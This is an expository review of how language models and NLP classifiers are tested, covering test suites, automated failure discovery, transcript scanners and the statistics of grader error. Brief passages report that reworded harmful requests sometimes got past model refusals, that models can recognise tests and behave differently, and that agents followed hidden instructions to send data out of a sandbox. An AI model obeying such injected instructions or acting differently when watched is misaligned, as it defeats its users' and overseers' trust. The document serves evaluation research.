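This drop means that about one family in five contained a prompt that GPT-5 failed, but it doesn't prove that rewording itself confuses the model. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt independently, it would pass all ten in a family only about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). The actual figure is higher, so its failures were concentrated in some families. The rankings also changed when models had to pass all ten prompts. Gemma-3-IT-27B, for example, rose from 17th among the open models on single prompts to 7th.

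Some formats are still very hard for more recent models. One task in *ComplexIF* (2026) asks for a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models, from the Claude family and from developers of open models, failed all 369 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 4 of its 31 attempts, so the requirement can be met and the grader does not reject every story. Different models did best on the benchmark's two halves, which test rules that a program can check, such as formatting, and instructions about meaning. Each of these models missed an instruction of the kind tested in the other half.

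Even a simple format failure may need closer inspection, because models can break the same rule for different reasons. One rule in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) bans a particular letter. GPT-5.2 broke it 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it used the letter while explaining that the task wasn't feasible. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke it 628 times, and 566 of those were failed attempts to follow it. A developer would need to respond to the two models differently, even though their failure counts are fairly close.

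Developers' published statements about how their models behave can supply properties to test. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, collected 56 safety claims from the reports that accompanied Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that only 29 could be tested with prompts. Most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat.

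The two models refused 94 and 93 of 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Moshood and colleagues then generated 1,836 reworded versions. Three grading models flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these cases. In about half of the 312, the reworded request no longer had the same harmful intent.

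Although the confirmed failures were rare, they contradicted 6 of the 9 claims the refusal tests covered. A team that relied on the automatic count would have reported about 16 times too many failures. It might also have missed some real ones, since people reviewed only the cases the graders had flagged.

False alarms are a general problem when a program rewords the inputs. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 rules about how outputs should change or stay the same when an input changes. They applied 36 of the rules to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18% of the tests on average. They examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Language is ambiguous, and a supposed paraphrase often means something slightly different from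 the original.

A confirmed failure may also be hard to fix. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads a programmer to the faulty code. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters trained on data the tester never saw. The shop can rewrite its instructions or add a filter, but it probably can't fix the model itself.

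### Do the failures of 2020 persist?

HateCheck offers the clearest comparison, because researchers ran the same 3,728 cases on much newer models. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, report macro-F1 scores of 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives hateful and harmless texts equal weight, and a perfect score is 1.

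They don't give a separate result for negated hate, but we can work out the minimum accuracy. A score of about 0.975 corresponds to roughly 75 to 80 mistakes if they are all false alarms. Even if every one were among the suite's 133 cases of negated hate, the models would have classified about 40% of those cases correctly, compared with 4% to 13% for three of the four systems in 2020. The true figure is probably much higher. Some of the improvement could come from models having seen the cases during training, since they have been public for years.

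Models have improved more slowly at handling negation in general. *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023) found that accuracy at detecting negation rose from 50% for GPT-2, the same as guessing, to 60.6% for GPT-3 and 78.3% for GPT-4. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024) found that negation still caused consistent failures in two small sentiment classifiers, even though they scored 92.4% and 91.0% on a standard benchmark of film reviews.

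Current models still make mistakes when negation appears in less familiar forms. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The answer should change, so this is a directional test. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 60.3%. On average across the six open models in the study, the models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

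These questions are strange, and a person who typed one might have made a mistake. The results are evidence that models don't always process the word "not", but they don't show that a customer who writes "do not cancel the blue one" has a 50% chance of losing the order.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) used more natural material. They filled templates to produce 14,320 questions about what follows from words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir is probably going to the party, is it true that he might be there? They scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", so a model that always said "yes" would score zero. Only 9 of 29 models did better than chance.

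Some models' accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between plain and negated versions of the same question. Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the question used "incorrect" or "not correct". Politeness may explain part of this, since "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Most of the models were open, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial systems.

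Systems have also continued to misclassify reclaimed slurs. In HateCheck's original experiments, no system classified more than 40% of them correctly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems on 300 real posts labelled by members of the affected communities. None reliably matched the communities' judgement, and giving the systems explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. The systems included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are no longer current, so the results may not hold for the latest models.

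The 2020 results are therefore a poor guide to which sentences a modern assistant will misread. A shop that copied CheckList's sentiment tests might find that its assistant passes them all. The shop would learn more by testing the assistant on negations from its own customers' messages.

### What a pass means

Passing a test shows only that the system didn't fail on the cases tested. Röttger and colleagues warn that good results on HateCheck reveal only "the absence of a particular weakness", and they recommend using it alongside held-out tests on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues say much the same about fairness. The commercial services they tested correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but this rules out only the crudest kind of bias.

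By the rule of three, if a system gets all 133 cases of negated hate right and the cases are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 2%. But the cases seem to come from only 19 templates, each filled in with seven groups. If changing the group never affects the result, the 133 cases amount to only 19 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 15%. Both figures apply only to sentences like the ones in the test.

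Real posts can be much harder to classify than HateCheck's test cases. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol scored above 0.97 on HateCheck but between 0.68 and 0.78 on two collections of real social media posts. On one collection, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because people disagree about real posts and HateCheck includes only cases on which they agree. Even so, a moderation team that chose Luna for its HateCheck score could be surprised by how many harmless posts it flags. Paschalides and colleagues advise testing on a sample labelled under the platform's own policy.

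A suite can also appear to cover a property without testing it. Of the 29 testable claims that Moshood and colleagues identified, 12 had no suitable prompt in the benchmark, even though it covered the same broad subjects. They report these claims as "not covered", and claims with suitable prompts but no confirmed failure as "no counterexample observed" rather than verified. The shop could do the same in its release report, for example by listing premature cancellation notices as "no failures in 500 cases from 40 templates" and complaints about late Christmas presents as "not covered".

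## Can automated methods find failures nobody thought to test for?

The shop can list complaints about late Christmas presents as "not covered" only because someone has thought of them. A fault that nobody has imagined won't appear in the release report. Language models can help look for such faults by writing test messages, sorting failures into groups, or holding and reading far more conversations than the shop's staff could. People still have to do part of the work, and their part often determines what a method can find.

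### Writing tests for a chosen property

Ferrando, Sperber and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation*, used ChatGPT to write tests for translation systems. A sentence can have many correct translations, so for most properties they checked a single item in each one:

1. A person chooses a property, such as units of measurement, and writes a few example sentences.
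2. ChatGPT writes 1,000 varied sentences, each containing one marked unit, such as "miles".
3. ChatGPT lists the acceptable translations of that unit. In German, these are "Meilen" and "mi".
4. The system translates the sentences, and a program passes each translation that contains an item from the list.

The tests found faults that the overall scores did not show. The system with the best overall scores for English to Spanish did poorly on whole numbers because it kept the English comma between thousands, which is acceptable in some countries but not others. Systems built for a single pair of languages translated words inside web addresses, which would break the links.

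Ferrando and colleagues then read 100 passes and 100 failures for each property. For units, large numbers and currencies, ChatGPT's lists left out some correct translations, so the program marked good outputs as failures. After people corrected the lists, these errors almost disappeared from a fresh sample. Idioms were harder because the program had to determine whether a translation was closer to a correct version or to an overly literal one. Of 100 idiom passes in each language, 59 were wrong in German and 50 in Spanish.

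They argue that automated behavioural testing can "reduce or eliminate the need for manual inspection" if it covers enough properties. That condition is hard to meet. People chose the nine properties based on earlier research, and ChatGPT supplied new examples of them. It could likewise write 1,000 questions about the shop's return fees, but testing with those wouldn't reveal that the assistant keeps asking for order numbers customers have already given.

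### Looking where two models disagree

*SYNTHEVAL* doesn't need a list of properties at the start. In its test of sentiment classifiers, the search worked like this:

1. LLaMA 2, a small open language model, writes 100,000 sentences from five-word prompts taken from film reviews.
2. LLaMA 2 and the classifier both label every sentence as positive or negative.
3. A program selects the 10,000 sentences on which their probabilities differ most.
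4. People look through these for recurring phrases, work out what might be confusing the classifier, and write a template with a known answer for each pattern.
5. The classifier labels hundreds or thousands of sentences made from each template.

This produced 12 patterns. The classifier that had scored 92.4% on benchmark film reviews failed 3,731 of 4,814 sentences (78%) like "I thought this book was awful. But I was wrong." For an almost identical template, *SYNTHEVAL* gives an accuracy of about 10%, or a failure rate of about 90%. The exact rate is unclear, but the classifier plainly can't handle this construction. A smaller classifier misclassified every sentence containing "I was blown away by this book".

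People also noticed that the classifiers misread irony, but irony never became a test because they couldn't find a template that would reliably produce ironic sentences.

A sentence that both models get wrong causes no disagreement, so the program is unlikely to select it. LLaMA 2 scored 93.0% on the same benchmark, hardly better than the classifier it was helping to test, and the two may share some errors. If the shop compared its assistant with a rival's, it would miss any fault they shared.

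### Steering the search by hand

AdaTest keeps a person involved throughout the search. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a loop that can start from tests the system already passes:

1. The person supplies a few tests on one topic.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, reads about seven of them and suggests dozens more.
3. A program runs the suggestions on the system and puts the likeliest failures at the top.
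4. The person reads the top few, discards any with the wrong expected answer, and sorts the rest into subtopics.
5. The tests that the person keeps become examples for the next round.

One user began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier correctly gave no chance of being positive. The user then accepted "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which the classifier gave a 0.28 probability of being positive, and eventually reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it wrongly gave 0.94. Users also have to catch GPT-3's mistakes, such as its suggestion that a classifier should not label "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative.

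Ten experts tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2 using AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. On some of the topics, the sentiment classifier had failed at most 4% of the original CheckList tests. It correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but called "I really like this place" neutral, a difference few people would think to test.

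In a second study, 24 people without technical training found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as by writing sentences themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may have helped. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold advantage.

The results also depended on who guided the search. Participants looked for harmless political comments that a moderation system wrongly flagged as toxic. Other raters accepted the examples twice as often when participants wrote from their own political perspective as when they imagined the other side's. A shop that wants to know how its assistant treats deaf customers should therefore ask deaf people to run the search.

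Failures per minute is a limited measure of discovery, because a search that builds on its own successes may find many examples of the same few faults. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a model that had been repeatedly tested with AdaTest and repaired until new failures were hard to find, and still found about five more sub-categories of bug for each concept. The comparison was meant to show that a competing tool worked better, but it also suggests that many faults may remain when a search stops finding new failures.

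Repairs can create new faults too. After Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a classifier to stop labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative, it began labelling strongly negative ones as neutral. They found this by searching again, so a team should repeat the search after every fix.

The later AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), adds a "Not sure" option for outputs that the tester can't classify as right or wrong. This is useful when people are still working out their standards.

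### Grouping failures into slices

A team that already has thousands of failures can use a program to find what they have in common. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this slice discovery. Their method, *Domino*, converts each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs lie close together, and looks for regions where errors are common. It then describes each region with the phrase that best matches it.

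Domino was tested on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed most of the slices known to be there.

Domino outputs a set of examples that someone still has to interpret. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. The students saw 20 images at a time and described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were errors chosen at random. The researchers then checked each description on a sample of images that fitted it, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on those images.

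| Source of the 20 images | Images that fitted the student's description | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

The students' descriptions fitted significantly more of the images with either method than with random errors. For the share of correct descriptions, only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Those percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers couldn't find enough matching images to check the rest.

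A description that fitted the images well was no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images from Domino or PlaneSpot were right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the methods look for errors, so they may show an unrepresentative part of a group. A program might show the shop 20 failed conversations about kettles when the assistant had handled 500 others correctly. The shop should test its theory about kettles on new messages before acting on it. It should also ask more than one person for a theory, since all three students who saw the same set gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time.

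Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied the same problem in text. They use two measures to decide whether a group of inputs is worth describing:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

The shop's old version made 350 errors on 10,000 messages. Parcel questions account for 180 of them, a coverage of 51%, but their error ratio is 180/8,820, or 0.02. Cancellations with two open orders have a coverage of 23% and an error ratio of 80/20, or 4. The cancellations are a much clearer weakness, even though they contain fewer errors.

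The researchers took groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, such as particular topics in school mathematics, and checked whether automated methods could describe them from a model's wrong answers. A language model scored how well each description matched its group, from 1 to 5. Descriptions that scored 4 were generally detailed enough to use, but those that scored 3 often left out something important. The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5 in seven tests. A more elaborate clustering method never scored above 3.25.

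The errors studied came from models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and a newer model might write better descriptions. The scores also give no false-alarm rate, because they measure only whether a method recovered the known weaknesses. A method that also listed many imaginary weaknesses would not have lost points.

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) automates something close to the error analysis that Husain and Shankar recommend. A language model describes the fault in each rejected answer, then assigns it to an existing type or creates a new one. But the method only covers answers that an automatic evaluation has rejected, so if the shop's grader passes refund messages that leave out the £5 fee, it will miss them.

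*ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for failures and then groups them. Models with higher error rates had more groups (correlation 0.864), which the paper interprets as evidence that weaker models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but clustering can also produce more groups simply because there are more errors to divide, so the number of groups is not a reliable count of distinct faults.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

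Two tasks can look unrelated and still defeat the same models. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, uses this to group tasks from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following:

1. Run 2,664 tasks on 18 models and record each pass or failure, filling gaps with the model's average.
2. Keep the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed.
3. Group the tasks mainly by their pattern of passes and failures, giving a little weight to what the text is about.
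4. Have GPT-5.4 name each group after reading five typical tasks.

The result was 25 groups, most of which mixed tasks from different benchmarks. To see whether they were useful, Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the others, and used a small number of tasks to rank the left-out model's weaknesses. Kendall's τ measures the agreement with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

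| How the tasks were chosen | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread across benchmarks | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain results | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Spread across FailureScope's groups | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

FailureScope is therefore most useful to a team that can run only about 50 tasks. With 100 or more, simpler methods do as well or better.

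The groups also may not all describe weaknesses in the models. Saban counts 836 tasks as universal failures, and 809 of them come from two benchmarks, MBPP and MMLU. MBPP consists mostly of basic programming exercises, yet 453 of its 500 tasks are on the list. Leading models normally solve most MBPP tasks, so a fault in the scoring or set-up seems a likelier explanation. In a separate set of 363 conversations, Saban does attribute one group, which only GPT-5.4 failed, to a probable fault in the test software. Finding broken tests is useful, but someone has to read the tasks to recognise which tests are broken.

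Saban works at Patronus AI, which sells evaluation tools, so an independent team should repeat the work before others rely on it. The released code and data make that possible. Even if a repeat confirms the groups, they can contain only tasks that somebody has already written. FailureScope can show that known tasks share a weakness, but a shop would still need other ways to find a kind of message missing from all six benchmarks.

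### Agents that hold test conversations

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri can create situations that are missing from existing data. A researcher starts with a question about a model's behaviour. An automated agent then holds multi-turn conversations with the model, simulating the users and any tools it needs, and Petri scores and summarises the results. Testing one idea takes only minutes of a person's time. The shop could use Petri to test how its assistant treats a customer who keeps changing their mind, and might find an unrelated fault.

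People still influence what Petri tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to its library, along with measures against *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic says a model can often recognise a test from artificial details, and may then behave differently than it would elsewhere. Dish, an add-on to Petri 3.0, makes the tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software from the model's actual deployment. Anthropic has also linked Petri to Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth, so a researcher can follow up a surprising result.

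*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, now develops it. Wide use suggests that researchers find Petri helpful, but doesn't show what share of faults it finds. To measure that, they would have to run Petri on models with known faults and count how many it reports. Running it on models without those faults would give the rate of false alarms.

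### Reading transcripts by machine

The transcript of an agent that uses tools can be much too long to read routinely. Transluce, a research organisation, says that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages.

Transluce built Docent to analyse such records. In the current version, a database query selects the relevant transcripts, then a language model checks each one for a particular behaviour. According to Transluce's *Welcome to Docent*, teams use it to explain why an agent failed, compare versions of a model, and find faults in a benchmark. The shop could select every conversation in which a customer wrote again within an hour and ask the model what went wrong the first time. That query would miss customers who gave up without writing again.

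The AI Security Institute advises teams to check a subset of a scanner's results against human labels, using several annotators where the judgement is subjective. The choice of subset affects which errors they can find. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of the shop's 10,000 conversations, and staff check only those 100 and confirm faults in 60. They learn that 40% of the flags were false alarms, but they learn nothing about faults the scanner missed.

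To estimate how many faulty conversations the tool missed, the staff also have to read some that it didn't flag. If they read 300 of these at random and find no faults, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the 9,900 unflagged conversations, or 99, could still be faulty. The tool might then have caught only 60 of 159 faulty conversations, or 38%.

### People and programs on the same outputs

Johnson and colleagues' study comes closest to a direct comparison. The same students interpreted random errors and errors grouped by a program, all from one model, and did better with Domino's groups. But the study used photographs, and 20 random errors are a poor substitute for an expert reading whole conversations. The AdaTest experiments compared people writing tests with and without help, and *SYNTHEVAL*'s annotators read only what the program had selected. Neither can show how many faults a good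 reader would have found in the same outputs.

The shop could run this comparison itself. It would give the same 1,000 conversations to an experienced member of staff and to a transcript-reading tool, without letting either see the other's results, and have a second person confirm the faults. Suppose the reader finds 12 kinds of fault, the tool finds 15, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 21. The tool found half of the reader's 12 faults, so if it finds half of all faults, its 15 imply a total of about 30:

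12 × 15 / 6 = 30

About nine kinds of fault would then remain undiscovered in those conversations. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that the reader and the tool find faults independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

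## When can an automated pass or fail verdict be trusted?

That estimate also depends on a second person to confirm each fault. No one does this when a test suite grades thousands of conversations after every change, so the suite's counts are only as accurate as its graders. A grader can pass a real failure or flag an acceptable output, and how often it makes each error depends largely on the kind of property it checks.

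### From fixed rules to opinions

The most predictable graders apply a fixed rule, such as counting the words in a reply or comparing a refund with the amount in the shop's policy, so they always give the same reply the same verdict. When they are wrong, the rule itself is usually wrong. For example, Yang and Hou's rule-based grader seems to have rejected many correct answers to mathematics problems.

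Other graders check what actually happened by running a program the model wrote or looking in the order database, but they cover only what somebody thought to inspect.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared automated verdicts with human reviews of the same code. In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from real software projects. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of its work ready to use as is. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code worked but was poorly written, which the tests weren't designed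 to detect. The agents also couldn't respond to comments, as a human programmer would.

A third kind of grader compares two outputs, as in an invariance test. A program can do the comparison, but someone must correctly specify how the outputs should be related. Cho and colleagues examined failures of this kind by hand and found that only about 60% were real.

Some properties, such as whether a reply shows empathy, require a judgement about free text. A language model that makes this judgement is often called a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that early judges favoured longer answers and often changed their verdict when two answers swapped places. Only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the newer GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences between two answers 68%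 of the time. People also disagree with each other, so this figure doesn't show how far GPT-5.2 falls short of a human judge.

Having several models vote may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a panel of judges was equivalent to only a few independent votes because the judges' errors were correlated.

A team can sometimes replace part of a judgement with a rule. To detect premature cancellation notices, the shop could use a model only to find the sentence announcing the cancellation, then have a program compare the time of that message with the cancellation time in the order record.

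### Rare failures and false alarms

*Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that a grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Some papers on model judges swap the two terms because they treat a correct output as the "positive" case.

Suppose the shop grades 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a premature cancellation notice. Its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

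| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All conversations | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in twelve marks a real failure. If the shop treated the flag rate as the failure rate, it would report 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

The grader's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its verdicts can be trusted either. It gives the right verdict on 99.0% of the conversations, but a program that passed every conversation would be right on 99.9% and find no failures.

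If the shop knows the two error rates, it can correct the count. The flag rate is the sum of the real flags and the false ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%, the true rate.

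But if the shop believes the specificity is 99.1%, the estimate becomes 0.00189/0.891, or about 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If it believes the specificity is 98.9%, the estimate is slightly below zero. Changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point changes the number of false flags by about 100, which is as many as there are real failures.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often points from different reviewers were similar. On labelled examples, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, giving it a specificity of 96.8% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the estimate corrected for these errors had to be set to zero.

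Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty about the grader carries over into the corrected rate. If f is the true failure rate, p the flag rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[p(1 − p)/n + f² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − f)² c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of graded outputs, and people have labelled m₁ failures and m₀ acceptable outputs to measure the grader. When f is 0.001, f² is one in a million, so uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters. Uncertainty about specificity counts almost in full.

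To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 38,000 acceptable conversations. If they labelled 38,000 random conversations instead, they would find about 38 failures, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about a third of its value without any grader.

Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a grader's counts for its errors gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than using the same number of human labels to estimate it directly. Even with unlimited automated verdicts, correcting the counts of a grader with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is more precise only if the failure rate is above about 1%. They also compared the two methods for seven model judges using votes from Chatbot Arena, and direct human labelling was more precise for all seven. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate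 enough for the correction to be more precise.

For a rare fault, the shop can do better by having people check the flagged conversations. At a minute each, the 1,089 flagged conversations take about 18 hours to read, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 100,000. The readers would confirm 90 failures, and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives the true total of 100. This still relies on the shop's estimate of how many failures the grader misses. If the sensitivity were really 80%, the total would be about 112, a much smaller error than a slightly wrong specificity can cause.

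### How to measure a grader

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The team then counts the four combinations of human label and verdict in a *confusion matrix*, like the table above. Each property needs its own matrix because a combined score can hide differences between properties. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models could replace human raters when describing the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on their shapes.

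*AI Evals* recommends dividing the 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for a model judge into three parts. The first 10–20% can appear in the judge's instructions. The team uses another 40–45% to compare versions of the instructions, and keeps the rest for one final test. Without that test, the team could tailor the instructions to familiar examples and overestimate how well the judge would handle new ones.

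The second and third parts should each contain 30 to 50 passing examples and as many failing ones, if possible. A random sample won't contain enough failures if the fault is rare. The shop would have to read about 50,000 conversations to find 50 premature cancellation notices. It can collect failures from customer complaints and earlier tests instead. However, if the grader being tested helped find those failures, they will be the kind it recognises well, and its measured sensitivity will be too high.

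Testing a judge on 50 failures and 50 acceptable conversations can show that it is bad, but not that it is good enough to count rare failures. If it flags 45 of the 50 failures, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%. If it passes all 50 acceptable conversations, the rule of three still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 6%, or about 6,000 false flags in 100,000 conversations.

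### When the error rates change

The correction formula assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on new outputs as on the labelled ones. If so, the formula still works when failures become more or less common, as Lee and colleagues point out. But a grader's error rates can also change.

One case study in Saban's FailureScope paper examines 630 runs in which an agent received a hidden instruction to send data out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. A model judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and the sandbox recorded whether the agent had used the network. For one type of attack, the judge marked 73% to 100% of runs as successful, depending on which model was under attack, but none of these attacks had succeeded. The agents had only written out the steps as a rehearsal or sketch, and the judge counted this as carrying them out.

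The judge made the opposite mistake on two other types of attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reported no successes, but the sandbox recorded successful attacks in 30% and 13% of runs. Each percentage comes from only 30 runs, but that is enough to show that the judge could miss successful attacks.

The judge's specificity was therefore between 0 and 27% on the first type of attack, and its sensitivity for Sonnet was zero on the other two. No single pair of error rates describes this judge, so the correction formula couldn't have fixed its counts. The question could be answered directly from the network record, and a team that has such a record should use it.

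A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when the correction for judge error used the same labelled examples for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

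Fiedler traces the error to a difference in *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The two judges scored 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's. J is the denominator of the correction formula, so a small J magnifies any mistake. With separate labels for each model, the formula no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but one judge's interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

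On mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well, and the difference in J between them could have been chance. Sharing the labels still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind. So when two models are close, finding no clear difference in error rates is not enough to justify reusing old labels.

When the shop's supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, people should label some of the new model's conversations. If the shop replaces only the grader, it can test the new grader on conversations that people have already labelled. In either case, Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals, and stating whether the reported scores are corrected.

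### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses a small labelled sample to measure how far the automated result is off, then adjusts the result for the full set. The method can produce valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how good the grader is.

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 conversations for asking customers to repeat information. People label a random 500 of them and find the fault in 8%, while the grader flags 11% of the same 500. The grader's rate is 3 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9% for all 10,000 conversations.

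The refined version in *PPI++* (2023) adjusts how much the grader counts:

estimate = h + λ(G − g)

Here h is the failure rate people found in the sample, g is the grader's flag rate on the same sample, and G is its flag rate on everything. In the example, λ = 1 gives 8% + (12% − 11%) = 9%. When λ = 0, the estimate is just h. The method sets λ from the data, so a poor grader gets little weight, and the estimate is essentially never worse than one from the human labels alone.

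The labelled sample has to represent the conversations the shop wants to measure. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. The shop therefore shouldn't use the same 500 labels both to improve its grader and to correct the grader's results.

In Fiedler's biology comparison, *PPI++* with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Its mathematical guarantee of validity assumes enough representative labels, which a real evaluation may not have.

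In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive a rule for how much human labelling automated scores save when comparing two systems. If automated scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and automated score differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, and 0.9 saves about 81%.

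The same rule applies to a single failure rate, but the grader helps much less when failures are rare. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the shop's grader would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 80% if the fault occurred in 10% of conversations. If the fault occurred in 0.1%, the reduction would be about 7%, because most of the grader's flags would be false.

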